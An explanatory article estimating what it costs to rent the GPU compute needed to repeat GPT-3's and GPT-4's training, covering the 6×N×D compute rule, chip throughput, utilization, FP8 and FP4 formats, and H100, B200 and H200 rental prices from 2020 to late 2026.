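# The rental cost of rerunning past AI training compute

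## What it means to price an old training run again

The rerun cost of an AI model is the cost, at a given date, of renting enough computer chips to repeat the arithmetic of the model's training. The amount of arithmetic is fixed once training ends, but chips improve and rental prices move, so the rerun cost changes from year to year. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and 2023, the estimated rerun cost fell steeply until late 2025 and then rose in 2026, when rental prices climbed.

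People estimate the rental cost of repeating a past training run because it affects who can build a model of a given level. A price that a university or a mid-sized firm could pay allows more possible builders than one that only a handful of companies can raise the money for.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

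A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, defines it in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* as the operations needed to train the final version of the system, so experiments and abandoned attempts do not count. FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a speed, but many papers write "flops" for the amount, and chip makers write "TFLOPS" for the speed.

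Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule that needs only two numbers, the parameters (N) and the tokens the model processes in training (D):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from two stages of work on each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters by calculating how the error depends on them and on the intermediate results inside the model. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP per parameter.

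Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, published everything the rule requires. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion in the paper's own calculation) and processed 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about ten years to do this much.

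The rule leaves out a few things, most notably part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. The arithmetic for this part grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. For GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues' formula and the model's published dimensions (96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a text window of 2,048 tokens) put it at only about 1.4% of the forward pass. Some later models use only a portion of their parameters for each token. For those, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, counts only the active parameters when applying the rule.

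GPT-4 is a different case because OpenAI did not publish the inputs. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The report includes graphs with compute on one axis, but OpenAI scaled that axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can see how much less compute the test models used than GPT-4, but not the absolute amounts.

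Outsiders therefore estimate GPT-4's compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed, and utilization, which is the share of that top speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip, whose top speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30%, this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization.

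Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and labels the figure a rough estimate. It also lists 25,000 A100 chips for the run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) says the run lasted 90 to 100 days. At top speed, 25,000 A100s would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days, so the estimate implies a utilization of about one third, near the low end of the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. This consistency is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the estimate is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the duration.

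The central estimate is that GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, with an interval of about 26 to 140 times. Since the cost of a rerun is proportional to the number of operations, any dollar figure for GPT-4 has at least a fivefold range of uncertainty that the figure for GPT-3 does not have. The trend over time is more certain. If GPT-4 actually used half the estimated compute, its rerun cost would be half as large in both 2023 and 2026, and the ratio between the two would stay the same.

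### What a GPU-hour buys

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units, which designers first built for computer graphics and now adapt to AI. Cloud companies rent them by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out that the flat rate renters pay already covers electricity and the connections between chips. A thousand chips for an hour and one chip for a thousand hours are both a thousand GPU-hours, but only the thousand chips could finish a big training run in a reasonable time.

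A GPU-hour is a unit of time, so the amount of arithmetic done in one depends on the chip. Four generations of chips from the American company NVIDIA matter for the period since 2020.

| Chip | Launch | Number format | Peak throughput (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP in one hour at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | FP16 | 125 | 0.45 × 10¹⁸ |
| A100 | 2020 | BF16 | 312 | 1.12 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 | 2022 | BF16 | 989 | 3.56 × 10¹⁸ |
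| B200 | 2024 | BF16 | 2,250 | 8.10 × 10¹⁸ |

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on V100s. NVIDIA announced the V100 in May 2017 at 120 trillion FLOP/s, according to the launch text in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Launches Revolutionary Volta GPU Platform* (2017). A datasheet from NVIDIA (2018) gives the figure of 125 trillion that later sources use. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) supplies the A100 and B200 speeds and rounds the H100's to 990 trillion. The B200's date comes from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), which lists the GB200, a module with two B200 chips, under 2024.

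A B200 can do 18 times as much 16-bit arithmetic in an hour as a V100. If both chips reach the same utilization, a B200-hour could cost 18 times as much as a V100-hour and the price per operation would be the same. So a rise in the hourly price of GPUs does not by itself mean that computation has become more expensive, and anyone who compares rental prices across years has to know which chip each price refers to.

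Peak throughput is the manufacturer's figure for the chip's maximum speed. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. The V100 figure is for FP16 because NVIDIA introduced BF16 only with the A100 generation (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026). The H100 generation added an 8-bit format, FP8, and the B200 generation added a 4-bit one, FP4. Each halving of the bits doubles the peak speed. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in FP8 and 9,000 in FP4.

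Repeating a run is ambiguous because Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Someone could perform 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using FP8 to halve the chip time, and claim to have matched GPT-3's compute, although the arithmetic would be less precise than the original. Keeping the number format constant makes the comparison cleaner. Lee does this when comparing a modern data center with GPT-4's training, assuming 16-bit precision throughout.

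Specification sheets can also overstate the speed available for ordinary training. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats for a board of eight B200s, or 4,500 trillion per chip, which is twice the figure in the table. The higher number probably assumes structured sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the work when a set share of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that this roughly doubles the quoted speeds. Ordinary training does not have zeros in that pattern, so the lower "dense" figures are the right ones for this calculation. Using the higher number would halve the apparent cost.

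### Three costs that people confuse

"What does it cost to train GPT-4 now?" can mean at least two things, and a third question often gets mixed in with them.

The rerun cost covers only the arithmetic. It is what the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would cost on the chips and at the rental prices of a particular date. It does not depend on the quality of the resulting model.

The capability cost is what someone would have to spend at a given date to train a model that performs as well as the old one, by any method. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, so the capability cost can fall even when chips and rental prices don't change. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Epoch AI's director described how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, with modern techniques. Karpathy guessed that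 the original training had cost around $100,000, and he produced an equivalent model for about $700.

That is a fall of roughly 140 times in five years, but the $700 reflects better methods as well as better chips. Rerunning GPT-2's original operations would have benefited only from the chips, so the cost of that computation fell by less. Karpathy also acknowledged that the starting figure is a guess, so the multiple is only a rough indication of scale.

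Finally, there is the cost of training the best model of the day. The amount of arithmetic in this case isn't fixed, because developers keep choosing to do more of it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. It estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of leading runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. The growth isn't perfectly steady, and Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

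The cost of the leading training runs has risen while the rerun cost and the capability cost of older models have tended to fall. Headlines about billion-dollar training runs and about cheap copies of old models can therefore both be accurate, but neither kind settles the question the other addresses. For example, the price of the newest model is poor evidence of whether a smaller organisation could now afford GPT-4's compute.

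Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data center then running, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could perform 23 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or around 70 in the time that the original run took. Repeating GPT-4's compute would be a small job for the owner of such a site. But larger data centers also make far larger runs possible, which raises the cost of the best model.

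## Turning operations into dollars

The rerun cost depends on four numbers: the training compute, the chip's peak throughput, the utilization and the price of a GPU-hour.

cost = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip completes in an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Dividing the training compute by the bracketed part gives the number of GPU-hours.

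For GPT-3 on H100s in BF16, at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, the steps are:

1. Useful arithmetic per GPU-hour: 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
2. GPU-hours: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 220,000
3. Cost: 220,000 × $2 ≈ $440,000

A renter with 1,000 H100s would finish in about nine days. Renting 2,000 would halve the time at the same total cost, if utilization did not fall.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any input changes the result proportionally. A 10% higher price raises the cost of the rerun by 10%, and halving the utilization doubles it. GPT-3's training compute adds little uncertainty, since including the attention arithmetic would raise the cost by only about $6,000. The $2 price is a round figure for an H100, and rental prices have changed enough to need separate treatment.

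A newer chip changes both the number of GPU-hours needed and the price of each hour. At 40% utilization, rerunning GPT-3's training on B200s would take only about 97,000 GPU-hours, so it would be cheaper than on the older chip if B200s rented for less than about $4.55 an hour.

### Why 40%

No training run keeps its chips at peak speed. The chips have to wait for data from memory and other chips, and some of the work cannot use the fast matrix-multiplication circuits that the peak figure is based on.

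The formula needs model utilization, but some published figures are for hardware utilization. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. Hardware utilization includes this repeated work, while model utilization and the rule of 6 × N × D leave it out. *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) reports 57.8% hardware utilization and 46.2% model utilization for PaLM, a language model that Google trained on its own chips. Using the hardware figure would make PaLM's training look 20% cheaper than it was.

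Utilization of 40% is the middle of Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%, and it is close to the figure for one large run on H100s. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) cites 41% in BF16 for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s. Like GPT-3, the model uses all of its parameters for every token. In benchmark tests of the same model on 576 to 2,304 H100s, utilization stayed around 54%. Those tests used later software and far fewer chips, so they probably show what a well-tuned run can reach rather than what a renter should expect.

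### What software did for GPT-3 in 2024

Patel and Nishball, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, also report a benchmark of GPT-3 itself, with the original model's text window of 2,048 tokens. It compared versions of NVIDIA's training software from January to December 2024, using the same 128 H100s in an NVIDIA cluster.

| Number format | Utilization, January 2024 | Utilization, December 2024 | Cost of 300 billion tokens, January | Cost of 300 billion tokens, December |
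|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% | $368,000 | $232,000 |
| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | $218,000 | $162,000 |

The FP8 costs come from Patel and Nishball, and the BF16 costs follow from the formula at the same price of $1.42 per GPU-hour. This is what the chip costs its owner, with no profit margin for a company that rents it out. At $2 per GPU-hour, the December FP8 cost would be about $228,000.

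Software improvements alone cut the cost by more than a third in BF16 and by about a quarter in FP8. NVIDIA's engineers wrote faster routines for matrix multiplication and reduced the share of each chip's processing capacity used for communication between chips. Estimates of rerun costs over several years will miss such gains if they assume a fixed utilization of 40%.

The $162,000 estimate is a little over a third of the $440,000 in the worked case, although both are for GPT-3 on H100s. The lower price accounts for a factor of 1.4, the higher BF16 utilization for another 1.35, and the switch to FP8 for almost 1.5. Modest differences like these, multiplied together, explain why published estimates for the same model on the same chip can differ so much.

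The dollar totals extrapolate from a measured speed to 300 billion tokens, so they include no time lost to failures. At the December speed, 128 chips would need about 37 days. NVIDIA measured a slightly higher speed for the same setup. Its *Performance* tables for December 2024 list 794 tokens per second per chip in FP8. At that speed, 300 billion tokens would take 105,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 114,000 that $162,000 would buy at $1.42 per GPU-hour.

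The gains on H100s then slowed. In a larger test with 512 chips, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary for Large Language Models* gives 825 tokens per second per chip for the July 2024 software, 850 for December's and 824 for April 2025's. Patel and Nishball also found only a slight improvement for a small Llama model between November 2024 and April 2025. The large improvement in 2024 looks like the result of engineers learning to use a new chip, so projecting it forward at the same rate would be a mistake.

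### Number format

FP8 doubles an H100's peak throughput over BF16, to about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, but it cuts the cost by less than half because utilization is lower. In the December 2024 benchmark, an H100 achieved 39.5% of its peak with FP8, or 782 trillion useful FLOP/s, and 54% with BF16, or 534 trillion. FP8 was therefore about 1.46 times as fast, which reduced the cost by a little under a third.

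A rough calculation shows why FP8 less than doubles the speed. If a BF16 run spends 54% of its time on arithmetic at full speed and 46% waiting, FP8 halves the arithmetic time, to 27% of the original run, but leaves the waiting unchanged. The run then takes 73% as long, which makes it 1.37 times as fast. The measured gain is somewhat larger, probably because 8-bit numbers also take less time to move between chips.

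Other tests give similar results. Using April 2025 software, NVIDIA measured FP8 speedups on H100s ranging from 1.30 times for a model with 8 billion parameters to 1.53 times for one with 405 billion. On B200s the range was 1.28 to 1.37. Going from 8 bits to 4 has brought a smaller gain. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* lists 1,165 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, 1,547 in FP8 and 1,850 in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. The 4-bit run was 1.59 times as fast as the BF16 run, although the B200's peak speed is four times as high in 4-bit as in BF16.

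Whether an FP8 operation counts as the same amount of compute as a 16-bit one is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI's database treats them alike, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares machines only by their 16-bit speed and acknowledges that this misses the gains companies have made by moving to lower precision.

Requiring a rerun to round every number as the original run did would also rule out the BF16 case above, since OpenAI's V100s did not support BF16. A more useful test is whether the model learns equally well.

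There is fairly good evidence that FP8 training works about as well as 16-bit training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) compared the two for image and language models. Except for one small image model, the differences were no larger than those between two runs with different random starting values. NVIDIA found that results depend on how the software scales numbers to fit into 8 bits. When each small block of numbers had its own scale, the error during training closely followed that of the BF16 run. Using a single scale for a whole table of numbers led to slightly larger fluctuations in the error.

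An "FP8 run" is also only partly in FP8. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) simulates low-precision training. Like existing FP8 software, it reduces precision only for matrix multiplications and keeps the stored weights at their original precision. Four-bit training requires keeping more of the computation in higher precision. NVIDIA reports that training failed when the whole model used NVFP4, but that keeping the last four layers in BF16 was enough to stabilise it.

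So FP8 gives a fair price for training a model of GPT-3's size on the same number of tokens. But OpenAI did not have FP8 training in 2020, so part of the saving comes from better methods rather than cheaper arithmetic. For comparisons across years, FP8 works best as a second, lower estimate beside a 16-bit one.

BF16 is also still in use. Developers have been slow to change formats in the past, as Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* describes. Reflection trained its Beam model mainly in BF16, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), although the chips it used support both FP8 and FP4.

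The formula works only if utilization and peak throughput are based on the same number format, and papers differ in which format they use for utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines utilization against the peak of whichever format the run uses, while *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the BF16 peak even for 4-bit runs. An FP8 run that reaches 35% by the first definition reaches 70% by the second. Combining the 70% with the FP8 peak would halve the estimated cost.

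### Utilization on Blackwell chips

The first GPT-3 measurements on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, showed lower utilization than on the H100. In NVIDIA's *Performance* tables for April 2025, a B200 processed 1,523 GPT-3 tokens per second in FP8 and an H100 processed 824. The B200 was 1.85 times as fast, but its peak is almost 2.3 times as high, so its utilization by the 6 × N × D count was about 35%, compared with 44% for the H100.

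The GB200 system, which connects B200 chips more closely, was faster, at 1,804 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, the full 300 billion tokens would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost to a large owner in July 2026 at $1.86 per chip-hour. At that rate, GPT-3's arithmetic would cost about $86,000 in FP8, roughly half of the December 2024 figure for H100s. Like the $1.42, the $1.86 excludes any rental margin.

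NVIDIA's later tables drop GPT-3, so the 2026 evidence comes from other models, much of it from DeepSeek-V3. This Chinese model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Mixture-of-experts models like this one split part of each layer into many "experts" and send each token to a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

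The test system is the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell system with 72 chips in a rack. NVIDIA lists 720,000 trillion FP8 FLOP/s for the rack with structured sparsity, or 5,000 trillion per chip without it. For 8-bit training of DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's *Performance* tables give 1,088 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip with November 2025 software and 1,635 trillion with August 2026 software. The software improvements raised utilization from about 22% to 33% in nine months, which would cut the cost of a run by a third at a constant hourly price.

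Models that use all their parameters had less room to improve. Llama 3.1 405B reached 2,522 trillion FLOP/s on the GB300 in FP8 in November 2025, and NVIDIA lists 2,585 trillion for a release in early 2026, a rise from 50% to 52% of the chip's peak. Llama's design is much closer to GPT-3's, so its figures are the better guide to a GPT-3 rerun. GPT-4's design is unpublished, so it is unclear which of the two patterns it would follow.

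For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA also advertises a nearly threefold gain "in a single generation", from 606 trillion FLOP/s on the GB200 to 1,648 trillion on the GB300. Most of that gain comes from software, because the GB200 figure is an early result. With the August 2026 software, NVIDIA measured 1,276 trillion on the GB200, so the GB300 is only about 1.3 times as fast.

All of these are vendor benchmarks on a few hundred chips, and the one detailed account of a large Blackwell run shows much lower utilization. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports utilization of 21% of the BF16 peak in steady operation, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The job restarted 103 times, and a typical restart lost about an hour. Only 77% of the total time went into training steps that the company kept, partly because Reflection used the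 cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an average of about 14% of peak over the total time.

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token, so its utilization would be a poor estimate of GPT-3's. But its design does not seem to explain the whole shortfall, because DeepSeek-V3 is almost as sparse and reached about 38% of peak in NVIDIA's BF16 test on 256 GB300 chips. A renter who budgets from benchmark figures may therefore need considerably more GPU-hours than planned, especially on a first large run.

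A faster chip also costs more per hour, so the gain in training per dollar is smaller than the gain in speed. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA found that the GB200 in FP4 was up to 3.2 times as fast as the H100 in FP8 and did almost twice as much training per dollar at public rental prices.

### How far each input moves the estimate

The table below starts from the worked case and changes one input at a time, except in the last row. All figures are for GPT-3 on H100s. The 54% comes from the December 2024 benchmark, and the 30% is the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range. The $1.42 is SemiAnalysis' figure for the owner's cost, which a rental price would normally exceed, and the $3 is illustrative. The FP8 figure accounts for the lower utilization in that format. BF16 appears twice because there is little reason to choose a slower format.

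| Input | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (BF16) | 54%: $330,000 | 40%: $440,000 | 30%: $590,000 |
| Number format | FP8: $300,000 | BF16: $440,000 | BF16: $440,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.42: $310,000 | $2: $440,000 | $3: $660,000 |
| All three together | $160,000 | $440,000 | $880,000 |

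## Which rental price to use, and how it has moved

The rental price of an H100 depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Using the advertised rate would make any rerun look 29% more expensive than using the index.

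The lower figure is what renters paid, and the higher one is what sellers asked. The index also gives more weight to larger rentals, while the median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider counts about as much as a large one. CF Benchmarks (2026), which compiles price indexes, noted in July that no reference price for renting H100s was widely established. Anyone estimating a rerun cost therefore has to choose a price, and the right one depends mainly on how many chips the run needs and for how long.

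### Kinds of rental price

Two groups of companies rent out most AI chips. Hyperscalers are the giant general-purpose cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes the main kinds of deal they offer:

- On-demand rental has no minimum term. The provider posts a fixed price and seldom changes it.
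- Spot rental uses leftover capacity, at a price that moves with demand. The provider can usually take the chips back at short notice.
- Contracts commonly run from three months to three years. The two sides negotiate the price privately.
- Long-term deals run for four or five years. AI developers use them to secure tens of thousands of chips at once.

"Spot" can also mean the current price for immediate delivery, as it does in commodity markets. Some GPU indexes use the word in that sense, whether or not the provider can interrupt the rental.

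Posted on-demand prices are the easiest to find, but they react slowly. Providers cut them when too many chips are idle and raise them when every chip is in use, so posted prices can stay flat for months and then jump. Contracts account for most of the market by value, and their prices are rarely public.

Index makers deal with this in different ways. The company Ornn bases its GPU price index only on recorded transactions, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and renters each month for its one-year H100 contract index and checks their answers against actual deals.

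### Which price fits a long training run

Repeating GPT-4's compute in 95 days, about the length of the original run, would take about 6,500 H100s at 40% utilization. Spot rental suits this job poorly because the chips work in sync, so losing some of them stops the run until the renter finds replacements.

Spot prices can also be extreme. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 price was $2.31 in early March and $4.95 about six weeks later, so the Amazon price was roughly three to six times as high.

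A three-month contract would match the length of the run most closely. The one-year contract is the nearest kind with a long public price history, so it is the best basis for comparing dates. Its drawback is that the renter pays for all twelve months. An AI developer would have other work for the chips after the run ended, but a university repeating one old run might not.

Rerunning GPT-3's training would take a thousand H100s only about nine days, so on-demand rental is a reasonable choice if a provider has that many chips free.

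Using prices from four- and five-year deals would usually underestimate the cost of a rerun. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what providers earn per megawatt of data center capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts at several companies bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

These figures imply approximate hourly prices. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 chips in GB300 systems, so each megawatt provides 480 chips, or 4.2 million GPU-hours a year. At that rate, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year contracts between $2.30 and $4.45. The conversion is rough because the sites and chips differ. The companies may also have signed the five-year contracts before prices rose, which would explain part of the price gap.

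In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies were willing to pay more than the current rate to be sure of having chips later. It would therefore be wrong to assume a standard discount for long contracts.

### Prices from 2020 to late 2026

In 2020, Amazon's list price for a V100 was about $3.06 an hour on demand, or about $2 with a one-year commitment. Amazon began renting out A100s in November 2020 at about $4.10 an hour on demand, or $2.40 with a one-year commitment. Large customers could probably negotiate lower prices.

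The H100 has a better price record. The table below uses the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The range for one-year contracts covers the middle half of prices and assumes the renter pays about a quarter in advance. The composite index combines several kinds of price from many providers.

| Period | One-year contract, range | One-year contract, midpoint | Composite index |
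|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
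| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | – |

The one-year price fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025. It then rose by 38% in five months, which took it back to its level in the second quarter of 2024.

The composite index of H100 rental prices shows almost none of this rise. It stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, probably because it gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and includes prices that adjust slowly.

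By mid-October the index of completed rentals had risen 4.6% in a month, to $2.74. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" H100 price of $2.95 for November 28. An implied price is calculated from other prices rather than observed directly. For example, if a three-month contract costs $3.00 an hour and a six-month contract costs $2.80, the implied price for the last three months is $2.60. EconoTimes does not name the index behind the $2.95 or explain the calculation, so that figure is weaker evidence than the $2.74.

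Neither autumn figure is for a one-year contract, so neither continues the series in the table. Joining different series can produce very different trends. Between October 2025 and a year later, the price fell 4% if the composite index ($2.84) is compared with the index of completed rentals ($2.74), but more than doubled if the one-year contract price ($1.70) is compared with the median advertised rate ($3.53). The one-year contract price rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026.

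The same problem affects the comparison between the A100 and the H100. The A100 prices above are Amazon's list prices, while the one-year H100 prices come from a survey that includes many neoclouds, which tend to charge less. In the second half of 2023, the composite index was more than twice the one-year price for the same chip. Some of the apparent fall in the cost of computation between 2020 and 2023 therefore comes from comparing different kinds of prices and sellers.

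### Why prices rose in 2026

Most people in the industry had expected H100 rental prices to fall as Blackwell systems arrived, because Blackwell chips do more computation per dollar of running cost than H100s. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rental prices to a surge in demand while supply was growing more slowly than planned.

Much of the new demand came from AI agents, and some came from image and video generation. Agents work through long tasks in many steps and often run in groups, so they use far more computation than a chatbot answering one question. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, nearly tripled its annualised revenue in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. Developers with that kind of growth renewed their H100 contracts instead of letting them lapse, so fewer old chips returned to the market. Some renewed at the same hourly rate they had agreed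 two or three years earlier.

On the supply side, memory became much more expensive. By early 2026, contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new clusters. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was also short of capacity to make advanced chips. By the spring, renters had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September.

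SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells price data, so it has a commercial interest in the market it describes. Its account of the timing is still convincing because the one-year price began to climb in January and February, just as the spare capacity ran out.

Tunguz gives a more specific explanation, saying that jumps in the B200 price coincided with or followed major AI model releases. This timing is weak evidence of a cause, because developers release major models so often that a price jump in almost any month would come soon after one.

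Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents were still higher at the end of November than at the start of the year. Over the same period, the price customers pay to use AI models fell because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The price of using a model is therefore a poor guide to what a training run costs.

The shortage also showed signs of easing. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* on November 30 that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. The H100 does not seem to have become cheaper by then, since its implied price rose 2.1% in the week to November 28.

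### Price per operation across chip generations

The table below compares chips by the price of a GPU-hour divided by the number of 16-bit operations the chip can perform in that hour at peak. It does not adjust for utilization, which would raise all the figures.

| Chip and date | Kind of price | Price per GPU-hour | Price per 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2020 | Amazon list price, one year | $2.00 | $4.44 |
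| A100, late 2020 | Amazon list price, one year | $2.40 | $2.14 |
| H100, first half of 2023 | One-year contract | $3.05 | $0.86 |
| H100, October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $0.48 |
| H100, March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $0.66 |

The hourly price rose from the V100 to the A100 and again to the H100, but the price per operation fell each time because speed rose by more than the hourly price. The fall between 2020 and 2025 was large, even with some allowance for the change in the kind of price.

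The move to Blackwell has been less straightforward. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak throughput of an H100, so it is cheaper per operation only if it rents for less than about 2.3 times the price. The next table compares chips only within the same price series and includes the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same peak throughput. The Ornn figures come from Tunguz, who gives the B200 price and how far it exceeds the H200 price.

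| Date | Price series | Older chip | B200 | Price per operation on the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | Ornn | H200, $2.03 | $2.31 | 50% lower |
| About six weeks later | Ornn | H200, $3.15 | $4.95 | 31% lower |
| November 28, 2026 | Implied price | H200, $6.88 | $9.52 | 39% lower |
| November 28, 2026 | Implied price | H100, $2.95 | $9.52 | 42% higher |

In the spring, computation was clearly cheaper on the B200 than on the H100. By late November, at the implied prices, the H100 was cheaper per unit of computation than either of the newer chips. If an H100 rents for $2.95, a B200 would have to rent for less than about $6.70 to be cheaper per unit of computation.

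Other evidence suggests that the B200's implied price, though it looks high, is realistic for short rentals. It is very close to the roughly $9.50 implied by CoreWeave's three-to-six-month contracts, and below SpaceX's reduced rent of about $11, if that figure is also per GPU-hour. With a five-year commitment, at roughly $2.30 to $4.45, a Blackwell chip would still be cheaper per operation than an H100 at $2.74. The better chip for a rerun therefore depends on how long the renter will commit.

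The H200 cost more than twice as much to rent as the H100 although the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, which is the clearest sign that renters are paying for more than peak throughput. The difference is probably due to memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs large models for its customers. The H200 market may also be small and erratic, since the implied price jumped by 14.7% in one week. SemiAnalysis similarly found in the spring that the newest systems were best for running very large models but that H100s could offer the best value for training.

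These percentages assume equal utilization. In April 2025, NVIDIA measured a 1.85-fold speedup for the B200 over the H100 on GPT-3. At that speedup, the B200's disadvantage in late November would grow from 42% to about 74%, though later software has probably narrowed the gap.

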